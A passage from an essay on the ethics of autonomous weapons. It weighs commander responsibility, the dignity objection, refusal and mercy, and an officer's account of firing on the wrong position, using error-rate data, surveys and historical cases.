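The usual reply is that the commander is responsible for the decision to use the weapon, just as an artillery officer is responsible for firing near a village when some shells are bound to land wide. Deveraux similarly argues that people always control these weapons because they design them, give them missions, and decide when and where to use them. The UN draft states that responsibility "cannot be transferred to machines". But Sparrow asks whether it is fair to hold the commander responsible, and assigning responsibility by treaty does not necessarily make it fair.

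Better error data would make it easier to hold commanders responsible for wrongful attacks. If a machine wrongly attacks 3 in 1,000 harmless boats, a commander who activates it among 1,000 such boats should expect about three wrongful attacks. The chance of at least one is 95% if the errors are independent (1 − 0.997^1000 ≈ 0.95). A commander without the test results might honestly claim to be surprised, but one who has them cannot, and can fairly be asked why the risk was worth taking.

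If taking the risk was reasonable, though, perhaps nobody is to blame for the three boats. The same thing happens with human crews. US Central Command found that the Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado had followed its procedures and rules. If a weapon is unjust because nobody is to blame for a death it causes, it is hard to see how Patriot could be acceptable either. Sparrow could answer that the crew could have been blamed if they had been careless, whereas a machine never can be, whatever its error rate.

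### Dignity

Some critics object to killing by machine, however accurate the machine is. Christof Heyns, a South African lawyer who reported to the UN on unlawful killings, argued that a machine reduces its victims to data, and that people have a right not to be killed by the decision of something that cannot understand what a life is worth. *Politically unacceptable, morally repugnant, and should be banned* quotes a report by the UN Secretary-General that calls the targeting of humans by machines "a moral line that must not be crossed".

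Sceptics reply that war already kills people without anyone considering them as individuals, as when an artillery crew fires at a map reference. The soldiers in Kunar looked at the girls on the ridge and thought about whether to fire, but it is not obvious that this gave the girl who died any more dignity. Heyns's supporters can answer that some existing methods of killing are wrong too, or that an artillery officer at least understands that people might die.

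Error data show the consequences of each position but cannot settle the disagreement. If the navy rejects the more accurate machine out of respect for dignity, its crews will wrongly attack 5 more harmless boats in every 1,000. Someone who holds the dignity objection firmly will accept those extra attacks, and ought to be willing to defend that choice to the families of the people on those boats. Many others would presumably change their minds if the number of extra attacks were high enough. The objection also hardly applies when Phalanx shoots at a missile with nobody aboard.

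The public shares some of this unease. In January 2026, Jungherr and colleagues asked 9,000 people in nine countries about six military uses of AI that varied in lethality and in how much the machine decided. Fully autonomous lethal force had the least support in every country. People who thought it morally unacceptable for machines to make life-and-death decisions were less likely to support that use, but this belief made much less difference to their views of military AI in general. Better error data could persuade only some opponents, because earlier work cited by Jungherr and colleagues found that some people oppose these weapons on principle, while others' views depend on how well the weapons perform.

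### Refusal and mercy

People can refuse an unlawful order. At My Lai in Vietnam in 1968, the American helicopter pilot Hugh Thompson landed between US soldiers and the villagers they were killing, and got some of the villagers out. In a 2012 report, *Losing Humanity*, Human Rights Watch argued that robots would remove this check, and that a dictator could use them against a population that soldiers might refuse to fire on.

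Many of the soldiers at My Lai obeyed orders to kill civilians. According to the figures first published from a 2006 survey in Iraq, only 55% of soldiers and 40% of marines said they would report a comrade for injuring or killing an innocent non-combatant. Arkin's ethical governor would block every attack that its rules forbade, and its creators could test this by giving it unlawful orders. Researchers could give people similar orders in an exercise and compare how often the people and the system refused.

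Such a test would not address the fear about dictators, because the machine would refuse only as long as whoever controls its software wanted it to. A government planning a massacre could remove the rule from every copy in one update, whereas it would have to persuade or replace its soldiers one at a time. Addressing this fear requires evidence about who can change the software and who would notice, which an error rate measured under a law-abiding government does not provide.

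Soldiers sometimes show mercy to enemies they could lawfully kill. In *Just and Unjust Wars* (1977), the philosopher Michael Walzer collected soldiers' accounts of having an enemy in their sights and not shooting, because he was bathing or otherwise looked too much like an ordinary man. An engineer could program a machine to spare a bathing soldier, but a rule written in advance would cover only the cases its author thought of.

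The usual error data count this kind of mercy as a human error. In the table of four outcomes, a soldier who spares a lawful target who might fight again has missed a threat, so a machine that shot the bathing man would score better than a soldier who spared him. Testers could partly correct for this by asking people why they held fire and recording deliberate restraint separately. They would still have to decide whether such restraint is a fault or a virtue, and an army and a priest might disagree. Soldiers can also use their discretion to be cruel, as the surveys of misconduct show.

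### An officer who fired on the wrong position

In *We Shot the Wrong People*, Ramos (2026) argues for human judgment using a case in which his own judgment failed. In August 2009 he was leading a platoon of US Army Rangers in the mountains of eastern Afghanistan, twenty hours into a firefight. Radio intercepts indicated that the enemy was closing in. His snipers reported movement and his machine-gun team confirmed it, so he authorised them to fire. They hit the wrong location, and two Rangers were wounded. He immediately told his commander that the decision and the responsibility were his.

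Ramos does not conclude that a machine should have made the decision. In his view, autonomous weapons may work at high altitude or on the open ocean, where there is little to confuse them. But in close combat on the ground, a child crouching by a road might be playing, hiding, hurt or planting a bomb, and soldiers work out which from context and behaviour. Software compares patterns and produces probabilities, and Ramos does not think that more data or computing power will turn this into judgment.

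Ramos's distinction between sky and street is sensible but too simple, because serious mistakes happen in the sky too. Patriot shot down two friendly aircraft, and the *Vincennes* shot down an airliner. His claim about the street can be partly tested. Researchers could stage all four versions of the scene with the child by the road many times and see whether soldiers or software judged them better. If the software judged better, Ramos would need an argument that did not rest on accuracy. He has the beginnings of one in the call to his commander, since no machine could have taken responsibility as he did.

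He would still have liked software that day to combine the sensor feeds and point out contradictions, which he thinks might have changed the outcome. By his own account, however, everything he was told supported the same conclusion, so there may have been no contradiction to find. The software would have needed information he lacked, such as the exact position of his own men.
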